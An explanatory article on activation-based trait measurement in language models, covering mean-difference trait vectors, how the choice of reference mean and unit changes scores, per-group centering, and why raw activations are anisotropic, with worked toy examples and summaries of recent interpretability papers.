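# Baselines and centering in activation-based measurement of language models

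## How a trait score is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers can record if they run the model on their own machines. Activation-based measurement uses these numbers to score a trait such as warmth, honesty or fear. The researcher looks for a direction, in the space of the recorded numbers, that separates texts with the trait from texts without it. A new text's trait score is how far it lies along that direction. Like an altitude, the score means little until someone has chosen where zero is. The researcher makes that choice, and several others, before the model processes the new text.

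### Tokens, layers and directions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the "river" that came earlier. A small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, gives the two steps as equations, which in simplified form read:

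after attention: h′ = h + attention(h)

after the MLP: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector at one position. The plus signs mean that each step adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector is a running sum across layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer for one token. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, it is a list of 3,584 numbers.

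A reply of 200 tokens produces 200 activations at each layer. To get a single vector for the reply, researchers usually average them, number by number. This is convenient, but the average does not show where in the reply the tone changed, and one cruel sentence among twenty bland ones can have little effect on it. The alternative is to use the activation at a single token, often the last one before the reply begins, because attention can carry information from all earlier tokens to that position.

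Treating a trait as a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and moving an activation in that direction strengthens the concept. The hypothesis extends an older idea from systems that gave each word a vector. In those systems, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", as if gender were the same step from any starting word. The hypothesis is a working assumption (Akar adopts it as one), and it may hold better for some traits than for others.

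Researchers can use such a direction, called the trait vector when the concept is a trait, in two ways. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) defines probing as projecting activations onto the vector to measure how active the concept is, and steering as adding the vector to the activations to push the output toward the concept. Steering is the stronger test of whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, since a probe can pick up information that has no effect on the output. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-8B why anyone should prefer it to similar systems, the unsteered model gave a fairly ordinary sales pitch. After Scherbakov and colleagues steered it toward "overclaiming", its reply included the words "I am the ultimate genius".

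### From questionnaires to activations

Many researchers have measured a model's personality by giving it a personality test, but the answers are sensitive to small changes in the test's format. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) collects cases in which a model's profile changed because the answer options were labeled with letters instead of numbers, or because the scale was reversed. Such trivial edits can change a model's answers more than 70% of the time.

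Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the difference between models comes from such habits of answering. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk. A careful questionnaire has items that point opposite ways: agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. An anxious person accepts one and rejects the other. A respondent who simply leans toward high numbers accepts both. Among some 21,000 people, average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82, as they should. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so the models that agreed more with worrying also tended to agree more with keeping cool. Across the five personality traits in the main questionnaire, this response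 bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, against 9–16% between people. It was weaker in the most capable models but still there. (The figure concerns differences between models, so it undermines statements like "model A is more anxious than model B" more directly than statements about what all models have in common.)

Questionnaire results also carry over poorly to ordinary use. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked values and traits in eight open models twice, once by questionnaire and once by the probability each model assigned to various replies to everyday requests. Rankings from two questionnaires for the same traits had average correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, but the average correlations between questionnaire and reply rankings were only 0.11 to 0.31. This is partly because questionnaire items make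 it obvious what they test, so a model can easily produce the socially desirable answer.

Activations seem to let researchers measure a trait without relying on the model's description of itself. They may also reveal things that the model's output doesn't. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* that a classifier applied to a model's replies measures only the text, so it could miss a model giving way to a user's bias if the reply didn't show it.

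Activation-based scores do vary less when the prompts change. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) scored Qwen-2.5-7B on neuroticism, from 0 to 100, with ten variants of each method's prompts. A 50-item questionnaire gave an average of 45.0 with a standard deviation of 18.1, while the paper's activation-based method gave 36.45 with a standard deviation of 0.83. But a stable score can still be consistently too high or too low. A longer questionnaire gave the same model 38.5, and a judge model that rated its free-form answers gave it 28.79. The small spread of the activation-based score does not show which of the four scores is right.

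### One measurement, from prompt to score

Karny and colleagues followed a simple, typical procedure. They wanted a chat window that would show users how a chatbot's manner drifts during a conversation, and they chose six traits to display, including empathy.

The first step was to collect texts. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. One prompt in each pair instructed the chatbot to express the trait, such as empathy, and the other to express its opposite. The same model wrote 40 questions likely to bring the trait out. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered every question under all ten prompts, which made 400 replies per trait, and a judge model removed the replies that did not follow their prompt's instruction.

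The researchers then recorded the activations for each reply, averaged them over its tokens, and averaged the results over all the replies in each set. The trait vector is the empathetic mean minus the unempathetic mean. This method is called mean-difference extraction, and the subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets share, such as the English language, the 40 questions and the general manner of a chatbot. It doesn't remove other differences between the sets, so if the empathetic replies are also longer or use "you" more often, the vector will contain some of that as well.

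To score a live conversation, Karny and colleagues take the activation **a** at the last token of the user's message, before the model has written a word of its reply, and project it onto the trait vector **v**:

score = (**a** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

The dot product **a** · **v** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the squared length of **v** scales the score so that 1 means a distance along **v** equal to the gap between the two group means.

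In a toy example with two numbers per activation, the empathetic replies average (5, 8) and the unempathetic ones average (3, 8). Then **v** is (2, 0), and its squared length is 4. A new message with activation (6, 9) has a dot product of 12 with **v**, so its score is 12/4 = 3. The second number does not affect the score because its average is the same in both groups.

To choose the layer, Karny and colleagues had a model write system prompts that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, then kept the layer where the scores followed those levels most closely, which was the eleventh. A straight line accounted for at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. This close fit shows that the score rises when a prompt tells the chatbot to be more empathetic, for example, but not what the score means when the chatbot has no such instruction.

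### Where a reference enters

A slightly more general formula makes the hidden choices visible:

score = ((**a** − **m**) · **v**) / u

Here **m** is the activation that the researcher has chosen as the zero point, and u is the unit. In the procedure just described, **m** is a list of zeros and u is ‖**v**‖².

The comparison texts already build a reference into the direction **v**. Scherbakov and colleagues, who built vectors for 1,036 concepts from pairs of short stories, treat a direction as defined by both the concept and its opposite, because the same concept set against different opposites can yield different vectors. For example, honesty minus lying may differ from honesty minus tact. For its 240 character traits, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses replies written under instructions to suppress the trait as the comparison, while work on emotion vectors uses the average of many emotions.

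The zero point **m** determines what counts as having none of the trait. In the toy case, moving **m** to the midpoint between the two groups, (4, 8), lowers the score from 3 to 1 for the same message and vector. Ma and colleagues use the mean activation of replies the model gave when prompted to show none of the trait. Karny and colleagues subtract nothing, which puts zero at the origin of the space, and there is no particular reason to expect a message of moderate empathy to project there.

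The unit u determines what counts as a large score. It may be the length of the trait vector. Ma and colleagues instead set the two ends of the scale using a judge model's ratings of deliberately extreme replies, so their method still depends on judging text, which it was meant to avoid. When Scherbakov and colleagues compare several traits, they measure scores in standard deviations over a reference set. In their study of coding agents, they gave three models programming tasks whose tests could not all be passed, and the fear score rose in all three as the failures accumulated. They took both the zero and the standard deviation from the episode being scored, so its average score is zero by construction. The scores can therefore show that fear was stronger late in the episode than early, but not that the episode was fearful overall.

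Finally, researchers remove variation they consider irrelevant, which is another way of measuring against a reference. Scherbakov and colleagues drop the first 50 tokens of every story, write both stories of a pair from one shared setup, and average over five languages and ten genres. Others find the main directions in which activations vary across neutral texts and remove them. Each step involves a judgement about what is noise. If formal writing tends to be colder, for example, then removing formality from a measure of warmth also removes some of the warmth.

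### What a score may be evidence for

Suppose a model processes a condolence letter and the warmth score is high. Someone might conclude that the letter is warm, that the model is representing warmth at that moment in a way that could shape its next words, or, more boldly, that the model has a warm disposition. These conclusions need very different evidence.

A researcher can check the claim about the text against people's judgments. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built trait vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B for 385 scales, including warm–cold, and scored the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters who were not used to build the vectors. For the median character, the resulting profile correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings, which is modest but far above chance. One mismatch was Little John, whose blunt lines scored as cold, although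 people who know the Robin Hood stories rate him as a warm companion. Geng and colleagues conclude that the probe measures a "surface persona", the self that the words present. Any warmth or coldness it found was a property of Little John's lines, not of Qwen, which only processed them.

The claim about the model's present state needs evidence from inside the model, and it holds only for the present. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to give the opposite answer to every question. Then they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were along the direction, but true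 and false answers to questions about consciousness switched sides. When they used a script in which two models argued about consciousness, the reading swung back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, plainly framed as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing. In some cases, steering along the same direction had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Scherbakov and colleagues also point out that a large projection can come from a neighbouring, correlated direction, so a high score for warmth may be a high score for something that usually accompanies it.

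A disposition is a tendency that holds across situations, so a single reading, however accurate, cannot establish it. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected more suitable evidence in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They wrote over 2,000 everyday dilemmas, put them to 25 models, and sampled 20 replies to each. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has checked neither savings nor work schedule. All the people asked said to wait, but xAI's Grok 4 said to book. On questionnaires, all 25 models scored in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet when people were divided on a dilemma, most of the models recommended the impulsive course more than half the time.

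Trait scores share this problem even though they come from inside the model. Researchers usually build trait vectors from questionnaires, trait descriptions or finished replies, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that such a vector may capture a pattern of behaviour or only the wording used to express the trait. To call a model warm based on its activations, researchers would need scores from many situations, most of them not designed to elicit warmth, and some evidence that the scores predict the model's behaviour. They would also be assuming that the model has a stable tendency to measure, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether it does.

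## What changing the reference does to a score

Suppose two researchers score the same replies from the same model for warmth, and one reports that the model is slightly warm while the other reports that it is slightly cold. Neither may have made a mistake, because they may have subtracted different reference means. Simple algebra shows which of their findings must still agree.

Let **u** be the trait vector scaled to length 1, h(x) the activation for a text x, and **m** the reference mean. (In the previous section, u stood for the unit of measurement. From here on it is the direction.) The score is then

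s(x) = **u** · (h(x) − **m**)

which multiplies out to

s(x) = **u** · h(x) − **u** · **m**

The reference mean **m** may have thousands of entries, but it affects the score only through the single number **u** · **m**, which is the same for every text. A method without an explicit reference mean can include such a constant too. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses regression to predict characters' personality scores from activations, with the equation score = **w** · **a** + b. The intercept b shifts every score by a constant, as −**u** · **m** does, so the characters in the data determine the zero point without anyone choosing it explicitly.

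### Moving the zero point

If a researcher keeps **u** and replaces **m** with another reference mean **m′**, the new score is

s′(x) = s(x) + **u** · (**m** − **m′**)

Changing the reference shifts every text's score by the same amount. To see the consequences, suppose activations had only three numbers: a part common to all texts, register (high for conversational text, low for encyclopedic text), and warmth. Real activations don't have labelled entries like this, so the errors described below are hard to notice in practice.

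The warm answers average (10, 1, 3) and the cold answers average (10, 1, −1). Warm minus cold is (0, 0, 4), which scales to the unit vector **u** = (0, 0, 1), so only the third number affects the score. The table shows scores for four kinds of text, each measured from three zero points. Default answers are those the model gives without instructions on how to behave. The midpoint of the warm and cold means is (10, 1, 1).

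| Texts | Mean activation | Score from the warm–cold midpoint | Score from neutral text | Score from warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answers | (10, 1, 3) | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Default answers | (10, 1, 2) | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Neutral encyclopedia text | (10, −2, 0) | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Cold answers | (10, 1, −1) | −2 | −1 | −4 |

The model's default answers score +1 for warmth relative to the midpoint between warm and cold, +2 relative to an encyclopedia, and −1 relative to the answers it gives when told to be warm. All three scores are correct, but their signs mean little to a reader who doesn't know which reference was used.

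Rankings survive the move, since adding the same number to every score cannot change their order. AUROC survives too, because it depends only on which of two texts scores higher. So do differences between texts, standard deviations and correlations. Other quantities change:

| Quantity | From the midpoint | From neutral text | From warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the four kinds of text | warm, default, neutral, cold | same | same |
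| Default score minus cold score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sign of the default score | + | + | − |
| Warm score divided by default score | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Percentage change if training raises the default score by 1 | +100% | +50% | −100% |
| Kinds of text above a threshold of 1.5 | warm | warm, default | none |

The percentages are perhaps the easiest to misuse, because they depend on the choice of zero. The same training that "doubled the model's warmth" with one reference increased it by only 50% with encyclopedia text as the zero. With warm answers as the zero, the formula gives a 100% decrease, even though the score rose.

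None of this is peculiar to language models. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) called a scale with meaningful differences but a conventional zero an interval scale, with Celsius and Fahrenheit as the standard examples. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, since the same two days are at 68 °F and 50 °F. The general principle, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes it, is to use only statistics that stay the same under every equally legitimate way of assigning the numbers. (There is room for argument about "equally legitimate". If the question really is whether a model is warmer than an encyclopedia, then encyclopedia text is the right zero and the sign is informative.)

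Dividing all scores by a standard deviation, as Scherbakov and colleagues do, changes only the unit and preserves signs, ratios and rankings. However, if the reference mean and the standard deviation come from the same texts, replacing those texts changes both the zero and the unit, so even the sizes of differences between scores are no longer comparable.

A difference of 1 between scores is the same distance in activation space anywhere on the scale, but it may not always match the same increase in warmth. If it doesn't, the scores can rank warmth but can't measure how much it differs.

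### When the sign becomes a label

Stevens remarked that psychologists seldom need to worry about a true zero, because the traits they measure usually exist in people to a degree well above it. For example, they can compare two test-takers' intelligence without defining zero intelligence. Researchers who score traits from a language model's activations often can't ignore the zero point, because they put it somewhere in the middle of the data and give the two sides different names.

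In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) describe a tool that shows people what kind of chatbot their instructions will produce. The tool labels a positive score on one trait vector "sycophantic" and a negative score "honest". Like the researchers' later chat window, it subtracts no reference mean, so the boundary between the two labels is the origin of activation space, which was not chosen for its relation to honesty.

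The tool also divides positive scores by the highest score that deliberately extreme instructions produced, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. A given distance can then count for different amounts on the two sides of zero, so moving the zero changes the differences between scores, which a simple shift would preserve. In the warmth example, suppose the warm and cold answers are the extremes. Measured from the midpoint, the default, neutral and cold texts have rescaled scores of 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the gap between default and neutral is twice the gap between neutral and cold. Measured from the neutral text, the scores are 0.67, 0 and −1, and the gap between neutral and cold is the larger one.

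Participants in the study predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait, and their predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. That test compares levels, so choosing a different zero point could have changed the count. A correlation between predictions and raw scores would not have depended on the zero point.

### Thresholds and levels

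Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that traces variation in scores to its sources, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error consists of whatever changes the order of the scores. Absolute error also includes whatever raises or lowers all the scores together, as a strict examiner does. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates both with a simulation in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. The models' average grades ranged from 2.41 to 2.97. For a single grading by one model with one prompt, reliability was 0.74 for ranking the requests and 0.67 for their actual grades. Moving **m** adds only to absolute error, so it doesn't affect a study that ranks texts, but it can distort the results of one that uses a cut-off or compares its averages with another paper's.

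Changing the reference matters most in practice when a cut-off is borrowed from other data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted directions and thresholds for detecting compliance in each of 20 domains, then applied them to the other domains. The directions transferred with little loss, averaging an AUROC of 0.943 on other domains against 0.952 on their own. But thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates of 26–31% in the worst cases. A shifted zero point would produce this pattern, although a change in the spread of the scores could too.

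A simple shift in scores can't explain a fall in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the zero or the threshold is. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the AUROCs of five readouts fell from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on a set of closely matched pairs. Choosing new thresholds left a substantial error, as one would expect. Subtracting a different mean from all the activations can't repair such a drop either.

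### A separate reference for each group

All of these guarantees assume that every text has the same **m**. Researchers sometimes center each group of texts, or each model, on its own mean. The average score of group A is then

**u** · (mean of A − mean of A) = 0

and the same goes for every other group. If someone centered the warm answers on the warm mean and the cold answers on the cold mean, both would average zero, and the four-point gap that the trait vector was built to measure would be gone.

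Centering each group on its own mean preserves rankings within a group but can change rankings across groups. For example, if two letters score 1 and 3 for warmth and two chat messages score 4 and 6, centering gives both pairs scores of −1 and +1. The letter that scored 3 now ranks above the chat message that scored 4.

Centering removes differences in overall level, which is sometimes what the researcher wants. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares models by the log probability they assign to each text in a large set. It subtracts each model's own average, then each text's average over models. The centered scores show which texts each model predicts unusually well or poorly, which suits a map of how models resemble one another. They can't be used to find which model predicts text best overall, because every model now has the same average.

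*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses the same operation as a test. Other researchers had predicted the coordinates of places from a model's activations and taken the success as a sign of an internal map. Barenholtz subtracts each country's mean from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlates the remainders. A predictor that identifies only a place's country would get many places roughly right but score zero on this measure. The models order places poorly within countries, and most of their advantage over simple word vectors comes from getting the country right. With one reference for the whole world, it would be hard to distinguish the ability to identify a place's country from the ability to order places within it.

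The choice of reference also affects comparisons of dispositions across models. Two models have different activation spaces, so each needs its own **u** and **m**. If **m** is the mean of a model's default answers, every model has a default warmth of zero, so the scores cannot show differences in default warmth. If **m** is each model's mean activation on the same encyclopedia passages, the default scores can differ. Even then, a score of 2 in both models may not represent the same amount of warmth, because the scores are distances along different vectors in different spaces.

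### Differences of means and single means

Subtracting a reference mean can also affect the trait vector itself, depending on how the researcher built it. For a difference between two means **a** and **b**, a common offset **c** cancels:

(**a** − **c**) − (**b** − **c**) = **a** − **b**

So centering all the activations before computing warm minus cold gives the same vector as not centering them. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, rely on this in their study of models that produce both text and images. They subtract the overall mean before they compare single averages, such as those for happy images and happy sentences, and point out that this centering doesn't affect their steering vectors, which are differences. (The single averages need it because cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors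 point the same way, depends on the origin, as *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) notes. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), subtracting the overall mean lowered one such similarity from about 0.96 to below 0.4.)

A trait vector made from a single mean keeps the common part, because nothing is subtracted to cancel it. For example, the warm mean (10, 1, 3), scaled to length 1, is about (0.95, 0.10, 0.29), which is mostly the common part. Measured from the origin along this vector, warm answers score 10.49, default answers score 10.20, and cold answers and encyclopedia text both score 9.34. About 9.5 points of every score come from the common part. A cold answer with a common part of 11 instead of 10 would score 10.30, more than the default answers. Subtracting the warm–cold midpoint first turns the warm mean into (0, 0, 2), which points only along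 warmth.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, built emotion vectors from single means. For each of 171 emotions they averaged the activations over nine stories. They then removed the main directions of variation among 40 neutral stories, which they found with principal component analysis (PCA). As they describe the procedure, they did not subtract a mean across emotions. PCA ordinarily starts by subtracting the average of its data, so the directions it finds describe how neutral stories differ from one another, and removing them need not remove what all stories have in common. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which uses the same 171 emotions, subtracts the grand mean as well.

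The omission probably does little harm to the main result of van der Ben and colleagues. They applied PCA again, this time to the 171 emotion vectors, and found that the leading direction correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. This second PCA would have subtracted the offset that the vectors share. If someone instead took a single vector from the set, say the one for joy, and used it to score new texts, the offset would not be removed.

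### Changing the comparison texts

So far the direction has stayed fixed, or has changed only because of a common offset. Suppose the researcher has no cold answers and uses the encyclopedia text as the reference instead. Warm minus neutral is (0, 3, 3), which scales to **u** = (0, 0.71, 0.71). The warm answers were conversational and the encyclopedia text wasn't, so the direction now weights register and warmth equally.

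A cold answer differs from the neutral text by (0, 3, −1). Its score, with neutral text as the zero, is

0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × (−1) ≈ +1.41

So a plainly cold answer gets a positive warmth score because it is conversational. An encyclopedia passage with some warmth, (10, −2, 1), would score only 0.71. The order of the original four kinds of text also changes, with cold answers now scoring above neutral text.

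Moving the zero can hide this error but cannot correct it. From the midpoint of the warm and neutral means, the cold answer scores −0.71, which looks reassuring. But the neutral text scores −2.12, so it still ranks as colder than the cold answer. In general, when **u′** replaces **u** and the reference mean stays the same, the score changes by

s′(x) − s(x) = (**u′** − **u**) · (h(x) − **m**)

This change varies with the text, unlike the earlier shift, which was the same for every text. It can therefore alter differences between scores, rankings and AUROC, as well as everything that a new zero affects.

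The choice of comparison set can matter even when the set is a reasonable one. The direction in *The Assistant Axis* is the model's mean activation when it answers as its usual self, minus the average over a large set of roles it can play, from consultant to ghost. Including more roles like the ghost and fewer like the consultant would change that average and could change the direction of the axis. If one scores the roles relative to their own average, as Scherbakov and colleagues scored each coding episode, some scores will almost certainly be negative, however closely the whole set resembles the assistant. *The Assistant Axis* also finds a similar direction as the main axis of variation among the roles (cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models). This is evidence that the axis is more than a product of the subtraction, but both methods use the same roles.

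*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows more clearly how much a direction can turn in practice. Noël studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions built from differently worded prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for the same wording and different test items. When Noël kept the wording of the "test" prompts and changed only the "ordinary use" prompts they were compared with, the correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Because the scores were based on AUROC, the choice of zero point could not have caused the reversal.

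## Why raw activations share a large common component

In the warmth example, every activation began with the number 10, whatever the text. In many real models, too, two unrelated texts can produce activations that point in almost the same direction, a property researchers call anisotropy. The common part cancels when researchers subtract one mean from another, but it can outweigh everything else in a single mean or in the angle between two activations.

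### Two measures of anisotropy

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y**) / (‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of 0.016, which Zeng and colleagues use as a baseline for judging whether two steering vectors are related. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between random pairs of activations, which would be about 0 if activations spread evenly around the origin.

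The other common measure, the mean-norm ratio, is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations:

‖mean of **x**‖ / mean of ‖**x**‖

The ratio is near 0 when activations point in all directions and cancel out, and 1 when they all point the same way. For the four kinds of text in the warmth example, the ratio is 0.98 and the average cosine is 0.95.

In a large set of activations with similar lengths, the average cosine is roughly the square of the mean-norm ratio. This is because, for vectors of length 1, the squared length of the mean equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector with itself. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports figures that fit this relationship well for three models trained on code. In CodeLlama, for example, the lowest ratio at any layer was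 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest average cosine was 0.74.

### From word vectors to rogue dimensions

Researchers already knew about the common component from older systems that gave each word one fixed vector. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracted the mean of all the word vectors and then removed the few directions in which they varied most. The resulting vectors did better on tests such as judging word similarity and completing analogies, in several languages.

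Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied models whose word vectors depend on the surrounding text. In GPT-2, random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Other similarities must be compared with this baseline. For example, if a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the uses of that one word differ more than unrelated words do. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each similarity.

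Cai and colleagues (2021) found that activations in GPT-2 and BERT had a non-zero mean at every layer and formed separate clusters. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) found non-zero means in other open models and subtracted them to get better steering vectors (*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*).

The common component may be concentrated in very few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, could measure each dimension's contribution to the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of it. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99%. The leading dimension in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the others averaged close to 0, with a standard deviation below 1.

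Timkey and van Schijndel call the few dimensions that dominate cosine similarity "rogue dimensions". Their values change sharply at full stops and at the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence when they measured anisotropy. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet to zero, the model's predictions barely changed, so a cosine can depend mostly on dimensions that have little effect on the output.

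### Possible causes

Researchers disagree about where the common component comes from. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, mention three explanations. Biś and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the anisotropy to a shift that all the vectors share. Timkey and van Schijndel connect this shift with how often each token occurs in training. Godey and colleagues (2024) point to the attention mechanism. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) attribute the anisotropy to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training.

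These accounts may all be partly right, but attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running state. The final states for ten sentences, on subjects ranging from cats to quantum mechanics, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model's weights, which are the same for every sentence and push the state in the same direction. Averaging the model's outputs over each sentence's tokens instead gave a cosine similarity of only 0.453.

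### How large it is in current models

Recently reported average cosines vary widely. Holmström and colleagues measured 21 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into chatbots, and found average cosines of at least 0.86. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower values for chat models, as does *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) for Llama and Mistral models.

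| Model | Activations compared | Average cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 base models | Text in ten languages, at the layer where the languages mix most | 0.86–0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-7B | Averages over whole programs, across layers | 0.74–0.97 | Diera and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Averages over whole programs, across layers | 0.84–0.95 | Diera and colleagues |
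| Qwen3-8B | Last token before a reply, late layer | 0.62 | Sun and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Last token before a reply, late layer | 0.35 | Sun and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Last token before a reply, late layer | 0.21 | Sun and colleagues |
| Pythia | Last token of a prompt | about 0.8 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |
| Llama and Mistral | Last token of a prompt | about 0.2 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |

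Figures can differ widely even for a single model. Holmström and colleagues report 0.99 for the base version of Qwen3-8B, while Sun and colleagues report 0.62 for the chat version. The two groups used different layers, tokens and texts, so the chat version's extra training may explain little of the difference.

Averaging over tokens also tends to raise the cosine. Suppose each token's activation is the sum of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 10, with all the parts at right angles. The cosine between two tokens is then 100/200, or 0.5. In an average over 200 tokens, the squared length of the common part stays at 100, but that of the individual part shrinks to 100/200, or 0.5. The cosine between two such averages is 100/100.5, or about 0.995. Real tokens from one reply share a topic and a style, so their individual parts cancel less. Still, two trait means computed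 from hundreds of replies can be nearly parallel even if the model's token activations are only modestly anisotropic.

High anisotropy doesn't mean that something is wrong with the model. In tests by Holmström and colleagues, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were the best model families at transferring skills learned in English to other languages, and they were also among the most anisotropic.

### What centering does to a cosine

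The warm answers in the example average (10, 1, 3) and the cold answers average (10, 1, −1). Their dot product is 98 and their lengths are 10.49 and 10.10, so their cosine is about 0.925. By this measure, the warm and cold answers look nearly identical. Subtracting their midpoint, (10, 1, 1), leaves (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2), which have a cosine of −1.

The −1 isn't evidence that the model treats warmth and coldness as opposites. Any two different vectors have a cosine of −1 after centering on their midpoint, because the midpoint lies exactly between them. Other reference means give other answers:

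| Reference mean | Warm answers | Cold answers | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1, 3) | (10, 1, −1) | 0.93 |
| Neutral encyclopedia text | (0, 3, 3) | (0, 3, −1) | 0.45 |
| Average of all four kinds of text | (0, 0.75, 2) | (0, 0.75, −2) | −0.75 |
| Midpoint of warm and cold | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) | −1 |

Changing the reference mean shifts all trait scores by the same amount, but it can change a cosine from strongly positive to strongly negative. Centering category vectors on their grand mean makes them add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. If the centered vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs of n categories is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three categories but only −0.006 for 171 emotions. Traits in a small set may therefore look like opposites only because of centering.

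The same effect is visible in the study by Zeng and colleagues of models that produce both text and images. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, the average cosine was 0.75 between two text activations, 0.74 between two image activations and 0.65 between one of each. The researchers rescaled every activation to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The three averages fell to 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17. The negative figure doesn't make images the opposite of text, since the midpoint necessarily puts the two groups on opposite sides of zero. (The rescaling made little difference in UniAR. In another model, Emu3.5, text activations were about 19 times as long as image activations and would have dominated the comparison.)

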